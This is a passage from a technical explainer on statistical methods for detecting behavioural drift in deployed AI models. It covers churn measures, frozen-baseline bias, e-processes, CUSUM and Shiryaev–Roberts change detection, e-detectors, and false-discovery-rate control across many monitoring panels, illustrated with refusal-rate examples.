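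A churn monitor can miss some changes completely if its floor is measured only before the change. Suppose the model used to refuse a prompt half the time and now always refuses it. Two old responses disagree 50% of the time, and an old response disagrees with a new one equally often. Churn on this prompt therefore stays at the floor, even though the refusal rate has doubled.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* avoids this problem by measuring noise in both conditions. Its authors, Ning and Li, asked each question twice before a change and twice after it. They define excess churn as the disagreement between conditions minus the average disagreement within them. For a prompt with refusal probability p before and p′ after, the expected value is

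[p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] = (p − p′)²

This measure is zero only if the two probabilities are equal. For the prompt that went from 50% refusals to 100%, it is 0.25. Small shifts contribute little. For example, a change from 50% to 60% adds only 0.01.

Ning and Li tested a system that looks up web documents before answering. They kept the model and the instructions the same and expanded the search index from one section to seven. A second language model judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, with no information about which index had produced them. On 400 factual questions, answers from different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time. Repeated answers from the same index disagreed 10.9% of the time, so the excess was 10.25 points (95% interval 7.2 to 13.4). Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

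Much of the churn did not show up in the accuracy score. In 800 matched comparisons, 46 answers went from matching the reference answer to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which can't affect the score. Some of these changes were ordinary noise, but 40 of the 400 questions had a stable flip, meaning that the two answers from before the change agreed, the two from after it agreed, and the two pairs had different meanings. These 40 questions accounted for almost all of the excess churn.

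The result was weaker on a second set of 200 questions, where excess churn was 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. Rerunning 100 questions from the first set with another DeepSeek model gave 8.75 points of excess churn and a 3-point rise in accuracy. All the models came from one family and were tested on only one sequence of index expansions, so the results don't predict the effect of a different update. They are good evidence that a stable accuracy score can hide a real change in individual answers.

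The subtraction also leads to a bet that doesn't require a value for q₀. For each prompt, the bet multiplies the money by 1 + λD, where D is the agreement within conditions minus the agreement between them. For refusal labels with two calls in each condition, D is 1 for a stable flip, −0.5 if the two answers disagree within both conditions, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a stable flip doubles the money and a split in both conditions halves it. If the model hasn't changed, such double splits are twice as likely as stable flips, so the average factor is exactly 1 whatever the prompt's refusal probability.

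The bet needs four fresh calls per prompt, including two to the old version, and has little power to detect small shifts in probability. It would suit a planned index rebuild better than silent drift, because the team can keep both versions running during a rebuild, while the old version may already be gone when drift is silent.

### A frozen baseline can look like drift

The simplest monitoring plan is to record one snapshot in January and compare every later week with it. Suppose the panel has 80 prompts that the model refuses half the time, and its answers to the other 320 never vary. In January it happened to refuse 36 of the 80 and answer 44.

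In a later week, the unchanged model again refuses each of the 80 prompts with probability one half. On average, 22 of the 44 prompts it answered in January flip towards refusal, and 18 of the 36 it refused flip away from it. The same imbalance returns every week because the January record never changes. With exactly average flips each week, the directional e-process grows as follows:

| Week | Total flips towards refusal and away | E |
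|---|---|---|
| 13 | 286 and 234 | 0.74 |
| 26 | 572 and 468 | 7.1 |
| 39 | 858 and 702 | 78 |
| 52 | 1,144 and 936 | 910 |

The false alarm comes around week 32. The January snapshot was not unusual, since 80 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 36 to 44 about 43% of the time. Only an exact 40–40 split, which has a probability of about 9%, would leave the later flips balanced. A more uneven snapshot would cause a false alarm sooner.

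Every week, the monitor counted the chance imbalance in the January answers again as if it were new evidence. The refusal rate is higher than in the January snapshot by 4 prompts in 400, or 1 percentage point, but it is a mistake to treat the rate in that one snapshot as the model's true January refusal rate.

A frozen baseline can bias a churn monitor too. If 100 of the 400 prompts get a refusal 90% of the time and the others never vary, the expected churn between two fresh snapshots is 4.5%. But if the January snapshot happened to contain 13 answers to those 100 prompts instead of the expected 10, weekly churn against it would average 5.1%. A monitor that compared this churn with a floor of 4.5% would eventually raise a false alarm, even if the floor had been measured perfectly.

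### Remedies for a frozen baseline

The cleanest remedy is to call a pinned reference model every week alongside the model under test and compare only the fresh responses. If the two models have the same refusal probabilities, flips in the two directions are equally likely again. This doubles the weekly calls from 400 to 800 and requires a reference model that stays available and unchanged. The monitor would also miss a new safety filter that affected both models equally, even though users could see the change.

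If there is no pinned reference, the team could collect 52 complete snapshots in January and compare against a different one each week. The total number of calls over the year would be the same. Each comparison would have its own baseline noise, so one unlucky snapshot could not create a year-long trend. However, anything peculiar to January would still affect all 52 snapshots, and the team would have to pay for them before monitoring began.

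Repeated calls can also give a more accurate baseline for each prompt. With 25 January calls per prompt, the team can subtract the January refusal share from each new label. The typical baseline error is then a fifth as large as with one call, and a false trend takes very roughly 25 times as long to cause an alarm. Taking the majority label from the 25 calls would not help with the 80 unstable prompts. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, later responses would disagree with the majority label half the time, whichever label that is.

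More repeats delay the false alarm but don't rule it out, because the baseline estimate always has some error. Adding an allowance to the null hypothesis can solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's error rate has risen above an upper bound on the baseline plus a chosen tolerance. The bound allows for uncertainty about the baseline, and the tolerance allows for changes too small to matter.

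For a rise in refusals on a panel of 400 prompts, with 2.5% of the false-alarm allowance set aside for the baseline, Hoeffding's inequality puts the uncertainty after one January snapshot at 6.8 percentage points. This bound holds however variable the prompts are. If the team knew that only the 80 coin-toss prompts varied, about 2.2 points would be enough. With 25 January calls per prompt, even Hoeffding's bound falls to 1.4 points. An allowance for baseline uncertainty therefore works best with many repeats, because the 6.8 points needed after a single snapshot would hide the 3.5-point rise in the running example.

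The choice of tolerance is partly practical, since a team may not care about a half-point rise in refusals even if it is real. Xie warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or adapt while in use. Widening the tolerance doesn't distinguish the changes such an agent was supposed to make from other changes.

Tests of exchangeability need no special baseline. Snapshots are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order, as they would be from an unchanged model under steady conditions. The team can rank each new snapshot's refusal count among all the counts so far, breaking ties at random. A low count in January is only one entry in this ranking. If the snapshots are exchangeable, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of having the highest count, so a bettor can stake money on high ranks at fair odds.

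These tests are weak when there is little history before a change. With three snapshots before it and three after, the three later counts would be the highest by chance 1 time in 20, so even betting everything on that outcome would give an e-value of at most 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas also object that tests for any departure from a stable process can raise alarms about harmless changes. In a refusal monitor, a regular difference between weekday and weekend responses could trigger such an alarm.

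## How does detecting when a model changed differ from testing whether it differs?

A single e-process tests whether the null hypothesis has failed at any time since monitoring began. People running a product usually want an alarm soon after a change, whenever it happens. An e-process that started in January can be slow to react to a change in November, because it has lost most of its value over ten months of normal behaviour.

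### What quiet months do to an e-process

Suppose a team runs its 400 prompts on both the monitored model and a pinned reference each week, so that every comparison uses fresh responses, and sees about 16 flips a week. After a little over a year, it has seen 1,000 flips, 500 in each direction. The uniform mixture then equals 2¹⁰⁰⁰/(1001 × C(1000, 500)), or about 0.04, and has to grow 500-fold to reach 20.

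Now an update makes 11 of every 16 flips go towards refusal. A bettor who started that week would need about 70 flips to raise an alarm, or just over four weeks. The bettor who has been playing all along would need about 350 flips, or 22 weeks. Her running total changes slowly, and even when she reaches 20, only 55% of all the flips she has seen went towards refusal.

A fixed bet does much worse. If she always puts 70% on refusal, a quiet week with 8 flips each way multiplies her money by 0.25, and a changed week with 11 flips toward refusal and 5 away multiplies it by 3.15. After 52 quiet weeks, she would need 66 changed weeks for her money to reach 20.

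Dilution can also be part of the hypothesis. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's risk (its expected loss, such as an error rate), averaged over all steps so far, has risen above its original level. Suppose the error rate is 4% for 52 weeks and then jumps to 8%, and the team tolerates a rise of 1 percentage point. The running average doesn't pass 5% until the 18th week after the jump, so even a perfect test of that average wouldn't raise an alarm before then.

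### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts

Factories met this problem long before language models existed. E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954, and Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed an alternative in the 1960s. Both update a running statistic M with the latest evidence L. In the classical versions, L is the probability of the new data after the change divided by their probability before it. In the example, L is the factor by which one week's flips multiply the bettor's money. The rules are

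CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM tops the bettor's money up to 1 unit whenever it falls below that, so her losses don't build up over a long quiet period. Shiryaev–Roberts gives her an extra unit every week, whatever she already has. The table shows both methods from the last of many quiet weeks onward, with a constant 70% bet on refusal.

| Weeks since the change | Flips towards refusal and away | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
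|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 8 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 11 and 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 11 and 5 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 3 | 11 and 5 | 31 | 55 |
| 4 | 11 and 5 | 98 | 175 |
| 5 | 11 and 5 | 310 | 554 |
| 6 | 11 and 5 | 975 | 1,748 |

The top-ups add money that the bets didn't win, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a threshold of 20 no longer means a 5% lifetime risk. Statisticians instead judge these charts by their average run length, which is the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing changes, and their detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm. If the team knows the distribution of the data before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length. That requires a threshold computed for those exact distributions, which a team monitoring somebody else's model doesn't know.

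### The e-detector and its guarantee

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces the likelihood ratio in these charts with an e-process. The method starts a new e-process at every look and keeps all the earlier ones running. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up their values, and the CUSUM version takes the largest. If all the e-processes share the same bet each week, the two recursions above give these values without storing each e-process separately.

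An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ when the model hasn't changed. In the betting story, this means the expected amount of money on the table is at most the expected amount put in.

To see why the sum has this property, let τ be the week of the first alarm. The team funds a new game with 1 unit in each week that the monitor is still running. Whether it funds the game in week j depends only on earlier weeks, and from then on the game is fair, so its expected value when the monitor stops is at most 1. The expected total is therefore at most the expected number of games, which is E[τ]. If the alarm rule is that the total must reach A, then

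A ≤ E[M at τ] ≤ E[τ]

With a threshold of A, the average run length is at least A looks. If the team looks weekly, a threshold of 520 gives an average of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, before a false alarm. The largest game cannot exceed the sum, so the CUSUM version has the same guarantee at the same threshold. But it reacts more slowly, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the team knows enough about normal behaviour to compute a lower CUSUM threshold.

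The run length is measured in starts of new games, so its duration in weeks depends on how often the software starts one. If the software started a new e-process at every flip, a threshold of 520 would guarantee an average run of only 520 flips, or about 32 weeks. An average of ten years would then require a threshold of 8,320.

A team can easily make a related mistake by hand if its e-process falls to 0.04 and it resets the value to 1 but keeps the threshold at 20. If it does this whenever the value drops below 1, it is running a CUSUM chart with a guaranteed average run length of only 20 looks, which is less than five months.

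As with a single e-process, each week's bet must be fair given the past, so a frozen January snapshot can't be the baseline. The churn bet from the previous section works in the same recursion if the noise floor is correct.

Gary Lorden's older method starts a new sequential test at every look and raises an alarm when any of them rejects. Shin and colleagues show that this is also an e-detector, whose e-processes can only equal 0 or the full threshold. Lorden's method therefore doesn't count partial evidence, whereas the sum can raise an alarm when several recent starting dates each have moderate support.

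The team rarely knows in advance how large a change will be, so it can run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them. The average is also an e-detector but, as with e-values, the team can't use the largest instead. To watch for changes in both directions, the team could average a detector that puts 70% on refusal with one that puts 70% on the opposite direction. Only half the money is then bet on the direction in which behaviour changes, which adds about 0.6 weeks to the delay in the example. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, notes that the number of detectors needed in the mixture depends on the threshold and on how far apart normal and changed behaviour are.

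### Ten years on average, or 5% for ever

If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, a monitor with an average run length of ten years has about a 63% chance of raising at least one within ten years. A monitor that runs for long enough will almost certainly raise one.

A long average run length can also hide very bad behaviour. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a monitor that usually raises an alarm at its first look and otherwise uses an extremely high threshold. For instance, a monitor that raises an immediate alarm 99% of the time and uses a threshold of 52,000 the rest of the time would have an average run length of more than 520 looks.

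E-detectors can't behave like this. If the team stops at the first alarm or after m looks, whichever comes first, it has put in at most m units, so the chance of a false alarm by then is at most m/A, where A is the alarm threshold. With weekly looks and a threshold of 520, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 52/520, or 10%.

The alternative is to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Shin and colleagues point out that a team can do this and still start new games if the starting stakes total no more than 1. For example, it could stake 1/2 unit on the first week's game, 1/6 on the second and 1/(j(j + 1)) on week j's. These stakes never total more than 1, so an alarm at 20 has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. However, if the model changes after ten years, the bettor will have started the relevant game with less than four millionths of a unit.

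The next table shows how many weeks each rule takes to raise the alarm, again with a 70% bet, quiet weeks of 8 to 8 and changed weeks of 11 to 5.

| When the change comes | One e-process, 5% lifetime risk | Shrinking stakes, 5% lifetime risk | Shiryaev–Roberts, ten-year average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first look | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| After one year | 66 | 10 | 5 |
| After ten years | 635 | 14 | 5 |

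The single e-process is fastest if the change is already there when monitoring begins, so it is the right tool for checking whether a new release differs from the old one. With the uniform mixture instead of the fixed bet, it would need about 20 weeks to detect a change that came after one year without any, and 62 weeks after ten years, which is still too slow. With shrinking stakes, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time monitored before the change. The e-detector's delay doesn't keep growing, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

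A longer average run length adds little detection delay. The main term in Shin and colleagues' bound on the average delay is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of log L. At the growth rate in the example, raising the threshold to 5,200, for an average run length of a century, adds about two weeks. A weaker change has a much larger effect, since halving the growth rate roughly doubles the delay.

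### How well e-detectors perform

Shin and colleagues simulated a success rate that rose from 50% to 60%, with a target average run length of 500 observations. A CUSUM chart given both rates, with its threshold tuned by simulation, had a worst average delay of 91 observations. For a chart that estimated the new rate from the data, the worst average delay was 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used an untuned threshold of 500. Its delays were often shorter than those of the chart given both rates, especially when the change came late. It also had the lowest rate of alarms before the change in most settings.

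They then applied the method to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that LeBron James rejoined in 2014. The detector looked for a rise in the average margin from at most −1 point to more than +1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, late in James's first season back. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, did not raise one until 6 February 2016. This is only one example, but it fits the recommendation to use the sum. It also resembles drift monitoring, because a team's results vary from week to week even when nothing important has changed.

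These delays start when data arrive. If the model changes just after Monday's snapshot, the monitor collects no evidence of the change for a week. Cao studies this wait for monitors with a limited label budget and proves that it adds to the time needed to accumulate evidence. When the inputs also shift, a monitor can treat the shift as a cue to request more labels and avoid much of the wait. A fixed panel has no such cue because its prompts never change. Cao's bound shows that no schedule removes the wait in that case, but the team can shorten it by spreading its 400 weekly prompts over seven days. Evidence then accumulates at about the same rate, and the first post-change answers arrive within a day.

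### Monitoring harm instead of any change

Not every change deserves an alarm. In Cao's example from census data, a model that predicts income in California has an error rate of 17.1%. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differ from California's by a similar amount, so an alarm based on inputs alone would treat the two alike. But the model's error falls to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota.

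Podkopaev and Ramdas started the work on monitoring risk directly, with a test for whether risk has risen beyond a chosen tolerance. For a refusal panel, the loss could be 1 whenever the model refuses a harmless request. The test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, so it is designed to detect whether risk has become too high, not when it did. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the same setting as a change-detection problem, and the expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

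Timans and colleagues monitor a model whose decisions depend on an adjustable cut-off, such as the score above which it flags an image as an outlier. They run a separate betting process for each possible cut-off and discard a cut-off when its process reaches 1/δ. The null hypothesis is that the risk, given the past, stays below the limit at every step, so a brief violation makes it false even if the long-run average is fine. Each safe cut-off has at most a probability δ of ever being discarded. This guarantee doesn't cover all the cut-offs together, so it doesn't protect somebody who keeps switching to the best-looking one.

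Their rule of staking nothing while the average loss so far is below the limit reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose the limit is 4% and the loss averages 3% for 52 weeks, then jumps to 8%. The running average takes another 13 weeks to reach 4%, and the bettor stakes nothing until it passes that limit. This wait probably explains part of the delay in their image-classifier test. A stake based only on recent weeks would react sooner and still be valid.

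### Learning what to look for

A refusal monitor can detect only changes in refusals. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor choose what to measure as the data arrive. At each step, she guesses when a change might have happened, trains a classifier to tell texts before that point from texts after it, and bets that the next text will look more like the later group. A Shiryaev–Roberts sum combines the winnings.

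A fair bet requires the average classifier score for unchanged data, which Zhou and colleagues estimate from a calibration set of 30 texts collected before monitoring. Because they estimate it, the guarantee on the average run length holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations without a change, the observed average run length met its target in nearly every setting, but it fell short with 10 calibration examples and a target of 10,000 steps. A small error in the estimated average accumulates over a long run, so a team that wants a ten-year run length should probably collect more than 30 examples.

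The team tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. In the reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88% after 50 reviews. In the photographs, one change raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64%, and another raised the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. On 100 unchanged streams for each setting, the confidence bands for the average run length included the target or lay above it.

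Adaptive bettors detected the changes sooner than most monitors that tested a fixed direction. For the reviews, the fastest was a bettor that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the review mentions the atmosphere. It took only slightly longer than a monitor built with knowledge of the true change. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the right change did surprisingly badly, because the description didn't translate well into a direction in the texts' numerical representation.

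The clinical notes involved a real update to an AI scribe, which drafts notes of medical visits for clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, to correct. The vendor updated the scribe's model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues built streams of 100 notes from the 60 days before the update and 150 from the 60 days after it. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. This time the fastest monitors used general numerical representations of the text, alone or combined with the question-based bettor, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

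The questions still helped identify what had changed. On average, features indicating unneeded content in the draft applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it, which agreed with the rheumatologists' reports. The question-based monitor cost a median of $13.59 per stream in model calls.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on speed. The team didn't run the question-based bettor on unchanged streams, but argued that the other bettors' results carry over because the underlying code is the same. The team also drew each clinical stream at random from the notes before and after the update. The random draws remove ordinary trends within the 60 days, such as seasonal changes in patients, that would affect a live monitor.

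### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the team first has to find out whether the model or the measurement changed. Xie lists possible responses, including recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. Xie adds that guarantees calibrated on the old behaviour may no longer hold and may have to be rebuilt.

The e-detector gives a rough estimate of when the model changed. The e-process with the largest value usually started close to the first changed week, so the team can compare that week with the provider's changelog. With only 16 flips a week, the estimate could easily be off by a week or two.

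If the change is real and the team accepts the new behaviour, it needs a new baseline. Otherwise the monitor will raise the alarm again about every five or six weeks for a change the team already knows about. The team shouldn't build the baseline from the weeks that triggered the alarm. Those weeks stood out because their flips were unusually lopsided, so they probably exaggerate the change, and later snapshots would seem to drift back. Fresh snapshots avoid this bias, but they take time to collect, and a second change during that time would become part of the baseline. If the provider reverses the update, the team can go back to the old baseline.

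Next, the team restarts the e-detector at zero. The proof applies from that moment, so the next false alarm is again at least 520 looks away on average. Restarting doesn't use up a false-alarm budget, and the team can expect at most about one false alarm per decade however often it restarts, as long as each new baseline is sound.

Under a lifetime limit of 5%, however, the first run uses up its share even if its alarm was correct, because it could have raised a false alarm before the change. The team can stay within the limit by halving the allowance for each new run, as with yearly schedules of planned looks. This means planning from the start for thresholds of 40, 80, 160 and so on. At the growth rate in the example, each doubling delays detection by only about 0.6 weeks.

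## How are false alarms controlled across many panels?

A company that monitors four models, each on five topics in three languages, has 60 panels. If each panel's monitor has up to a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the company should expect up to three false alarms on average, even if no model changes. If the panels are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 95%.

Panels are rarely independent. A French panel may be a translation of the English one, so both contain the same borderline questions. One grader may label every reply, and one server setting can affect every panel for a model. These shared causes don't change the expected number of false alarms, but they make them occur in clusters. A method for many panels therefore has to work however the panels' errors are related.

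### Any false alarm, or the share of alarms that are false

One option is to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across all the panels. With K panels, Bonferroni's correction requires an e-value of K/α instead of 1/α. For 60 panels and α = 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to 1,200. The correction works however the panels depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the panels' separate chances.

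The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised together, where the share counts as zero if there are no alarms. An FDR of 5% is an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that 95% of tonight's alarms are correct.

If no model has changed, every alarm is false, so the share of alarms that are false is 100% whenever there is an alarm. The FDR then equals the chance of any false alarm. When some panels have changed, the FDR is the more lenient measure. Controlling the FDR suits a team that works through a list of flagged panels and can accept a few wasted investigations. If a single flag would make the team withdraw a model, Bonferroni's stricter guarantee seems more appropriate.

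### The e-BH procedure

The e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or e-BH, controls the FDR using e-values. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced it in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020). The team sorts its K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk). It then flags the k panels with the largest e-values, or none if no k qualifies.

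Take ten invented panels with α = 5%, so that the required value at rank k is 200/k:

| Rank k | e-value | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 200 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 6 | 3 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 28.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 |

e-BH flags three panels, because the third rank is the last at which the e-value is large enough. The second panel's e-value is too small for its own rank, but e-BH still flags that panel because the third one qualifies. Bonferroni's correction requires an e-value of at least 200 to flag any panel, so it flags only the first.

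The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short, and Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, sets it out. Let R be the number of flagged panels. Every flagged panel has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. The share of false alarms is the sum of 1/R over the flagged panels that haven't changed, so

share of false alarms ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the e-values of all unchanged panels)

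Each unchanged panel's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. If K₀ of the K panels are unchanged, the FDR is therefore at most αK₀/K, which is never more than α. The proof adds expected values rather than multiplying probabilities, so the bound holds however the panels depend on each other.

The guarantee applies to the list of flags as a whole, not to each part of it. Suppose the team adds ten panels for a model that it knows the provider has replaced, and all ten have very large e-values. With 20 panels, the required value at rank k is 400/k. The panel with an e-value of 30 moves to rank 14, where the required value is 28.6, so e-BH now flags it. Its own data haven't changed, but the added panels have lowered the value it has to reach. A team that wants a guarantee for the original ten panels should run e-BH on those ten alone.

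### One alarm for the whole set

Sometimes the team only wants to know whether any panel has changed. The average of the ten e-values is an e-value for the null hypothesis that no panel has changed, again however the panels depend on one another. Here the average is 46, well above the threshold of 20, so the team can reject that hypothesis, though the average doesn't identify which panels changed.

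Multiplying the e-values would give about 40 million, but the product is valid only if the panels are independent or each bet is fair given the results of the others. Suppose ten panels always share the same e-value, which is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average is still an e-value, but half the time their product is 1,024, which would raise a false alarm.

Whenever e-BH flags any panel, the test based on the average e-value also rejects. When e-BH flags k panels, each has an e-value of at least 200/k, so the ten values add up to at least 200 and average at least 20. The average test can also reject when e-BH flags nothing, as it does with e-values of 150 and 60 and eight values of 1, which average 21.8.

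Averaging e-values is weak when a provider's update shifts every panel a little. If each of the ten panels shows 24 flips towards refusal and 10 away from it, each e-value is 3.7, and so is their average. If the team pools all 340 flips into one e-process, the e-value is about 490 billion. Pooling requires the flips to be independent, so a question that appears in three languages should count once.

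Pooling, by contrast, is weak when only one panel changes, because the other nine add noise. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) report a similar trade-off in simulations of 100 data streams, each a series of observations such as one panel's weekly results. Methods designed for changes in very few streams were fastest when few streams changed, but their advantage shrank as more streams changed.

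### Benjamini–Hochberg with McNemar p-values

The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), from 1995, takes K p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/K. It then flags the k smallest p-values. e-BH applies the same procedure to 1 divided by each e-value.

BH is often more powerful than e-BH in a planned comparison. If all ten panels have flips of 24 to 10, each exact McNemar p-value is 0.024, and BH flags all ten because that is below 0.05. e-BH flags none because each e-value is 3.7, below the threshold of 20. If only one panel had this split and the others showed nothing, BH wouldn't flag it either, since the p-value threshold for a lone panel among ten is 0.005.

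McNemar p-values are valid only at one planned look, and BH also requires a condition on how the p-values depend on each other. Wang proves BH's guarantee for independent panels and for a form of positive dependence known as PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that a higher p-value on an unchanged panel never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. A shared grader that is too strict one night would probably shift the p-values of several tests for increased refusals in the same direction, which is harmless. But PRDS fails if one test is for a rise in refusals and another is for a fall on overlapping prompts, because a low p-value in one then tends to come with a high p-value in the other.

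If the K panels can depend on each other in any way, the limit on BH's FDR grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For ten panels this factor is 2.93, so a nominal 5% becomes at most 15%, and for 60 panels it becomes at most 23%. Wang notes that these limits can't be improved in general, though they describe the worst form of dependence, and the FDR for real panels probably stays much closer to 5%. A team that wants to guarantee an FDR of at most 5% with ten panels can run BH at 1.7%.

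BH also assumes that the individual p-values are valid. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) proposes BH for monitoring many input features at once, and shows how a single p-value can be wrong. Its example uses the population stability index, a common measure of how far the mix of categories in the data has moved. Suppose a team compares two samples of equal size, sorted into five categories, but ignores the sampling error in the older one. A nominal 5% test then has a false-alarm rate of about 31.5%, and correcting for multiple panels does not fix this.

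### Stopping when any panel looks interesting

If a team applies e-BH to e-processes at every look and stops when it likes, for instance once three panels have flags, it may not control the false discovery rate. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) explains why. An e-process for one panel is usually valid for stopping times that depend on that panel's own history, but the decision to stop depends on all the panels, and one panel's data may help predict another's future results.

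The counterexample uses two series of coin tosses, the second of which shows each toss of the first one step early. In a monitor, this could happen if two panels used the same replies but the labels reached panel B a week before they reached panel A. Suppose panel A has one flip a week, in either direction with equal probability, and a bettor always puts 75% of her money on refusal and the rest on the other direction. A flip toward refusal multiplies her money by 1.5 and a flip the other way multiplies it by 0.5, so the bet is fair because the multipliers average to 1.

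After the first week, the team looks at panel B, which already shows panel A's second flip. If that flip is towards refusal, the team waits for it to reach panel A. Otherwise, the team stops at once.

| First flip | Second flip | When the team stops | Money on panel A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | Towards refusal | Week 2 | 2.25 |
| Towards refusal | Away | Week 1 | 1.5 |
| Away | Towards refusal | Week 2 | 0.75 |
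| Away | Away | Week 1 | 0.5 |

The four outcomes are equally likely and average 1.25, so the money is no longer an e-value. Every bet on panel A was fair given panel A's own past, but the team took the second bet only when it knew it would win.

Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Given the prompts sent at a look, the new responses must be independent of everything recorded at earlier looks on any panel. Responses at the same look can depend on each other in any way, and the team can use earlier results to choose its next prompts. Fresh calls to an unchanged model generally meet this condition. Cached replies, a January snapshot shared by several panels, or a server fault that lasts for days can violate it. If labels arrive late, the team can wait until it has every label for that look and then update all the panels together.

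Even when the condition fails, the FDR for ten panels is at most about 15%. The chance that panel A's money is at least 20 when the team stops is still at most 5%, so 1 divided by that money is a valid p-value. Applying e-BH is then the same as applying BH to p-values with unknown dependence, which gives the 15% bound.

A full remedy also exists, but it makes panels much harder to flag. It uses an adjuster, a function that shrinks the highest value an e-process has reached so far. The result is an e-process even for someone who can see all the panels. One adjuster takes the square root of that highest value and subtracts 1. With it, a lone panel among ten would need to reach about 40,000 instead of 200 to be flagged. In the ten-panel example, if each panel is now at its highest value, the top three adjusted values are 15, 8.5 and 7.4, and e-BH flags nothing.

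### Does the guarantee cover earlier flags?

The e-BH guarantee covers the list of flags at the moment the team stops, but not a log of every flag the team has ever raised.

Flags can also disappear. Suppose the third panel's e-value in the example falls from 70 to 60 by the next look while the others stay the same. It no longer reaches 66.7, so e-BH now flags only the first panel. The second panel loses its flag even though its e-value is still 90.

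Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, object that a team using e-BH can regret collecting more data. With two panels and α = 5%, e-BH flags one panel if its e-value reaches 40, or both if both reach 20. Suppose the e-values are 30 and 10 in March, and 10 and 30 in April. e-BH flags nothing in either month. If the team had paused the first panel in March, both e-values would have been 30 in April and the team could have flagged both panels.

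Tavyrikov and colleagues show that applying e-BH to each panel's highest e-value so far can push the FDR above its intended level when panels are dependent. Ville's inequality justifies using the highest value only for a single panel. In their counterexample with α = 5%, both e-processes start at 10 with a probability of 10% and at 0 otherwise. At each step, either one doubles while the other halves, or both halve. Neither model has changed, but the FDR is about 1.08 times the intended level.

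That breach is small, and it doesn't occur when the panels are independent. In a simulation of 200 correlated tests, the same shortcut kept the error rate below its target. Adjusters restored the guarantee but appreciably reduced power.

A weaker guarantee covers the complete log. When each panel in the log was flagged, its e-value was at least 200 divided by the number of flags at that look, and therefore at least 200 divided by the length of the log. With ten panels, Wang's argument for p-values with unknown dependence then limits the expected share of false flags in the log to at most about 15%. A team could therefore quote a bound of 5% for its current list and about 15% for its complete log.

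### Boosted and closed versions of e-BH

e-BH usually has an FDR well below its target, which means that it gives up some power. With ten panels and α = 5%, it treats an e-value of 199 exactly like one of 100, because only the ten required values matter. Boosting makes use of this slack. If the team knows an e-value's distribution when nothing has changed, it can round each possible value down to the nearest required value, or to 0 if it is below 20. It then multiplies the original e-value by the largest factor that keeps the average of the rounded values at 1 or less.

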